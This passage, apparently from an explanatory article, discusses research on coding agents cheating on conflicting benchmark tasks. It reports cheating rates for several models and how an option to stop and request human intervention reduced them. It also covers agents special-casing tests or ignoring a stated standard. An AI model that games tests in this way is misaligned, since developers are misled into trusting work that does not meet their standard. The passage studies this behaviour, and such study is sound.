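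The third step works only if the agent uses the option of stopping. Zhong and colleagues tested this by letting agents end the task and request human intervention by submitting a short text. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The ordinary instructions had already told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, so the improvement probably came from giving them a definite action to take. Ending the task also removed any chance to cheat later, which may account for part of the drop.

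A critic can still say that the procedure depends on guesses. An agent that wrongly thinks the developer cares only about passing tests will consider a special case acceptable. The developer can prevent this mistake by stating the standard, as the ImpossibleBench prompts did. But GPT-5 often ignored the standard even then, and a better account of what the instruction means wouldn't have fixed that. If the developer doesn't state the standard, the best the agent can do is notice when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. KIberblick describes an example from the new Spec in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically. If the bank details on a bill have changed, the agent should ask before it pays.
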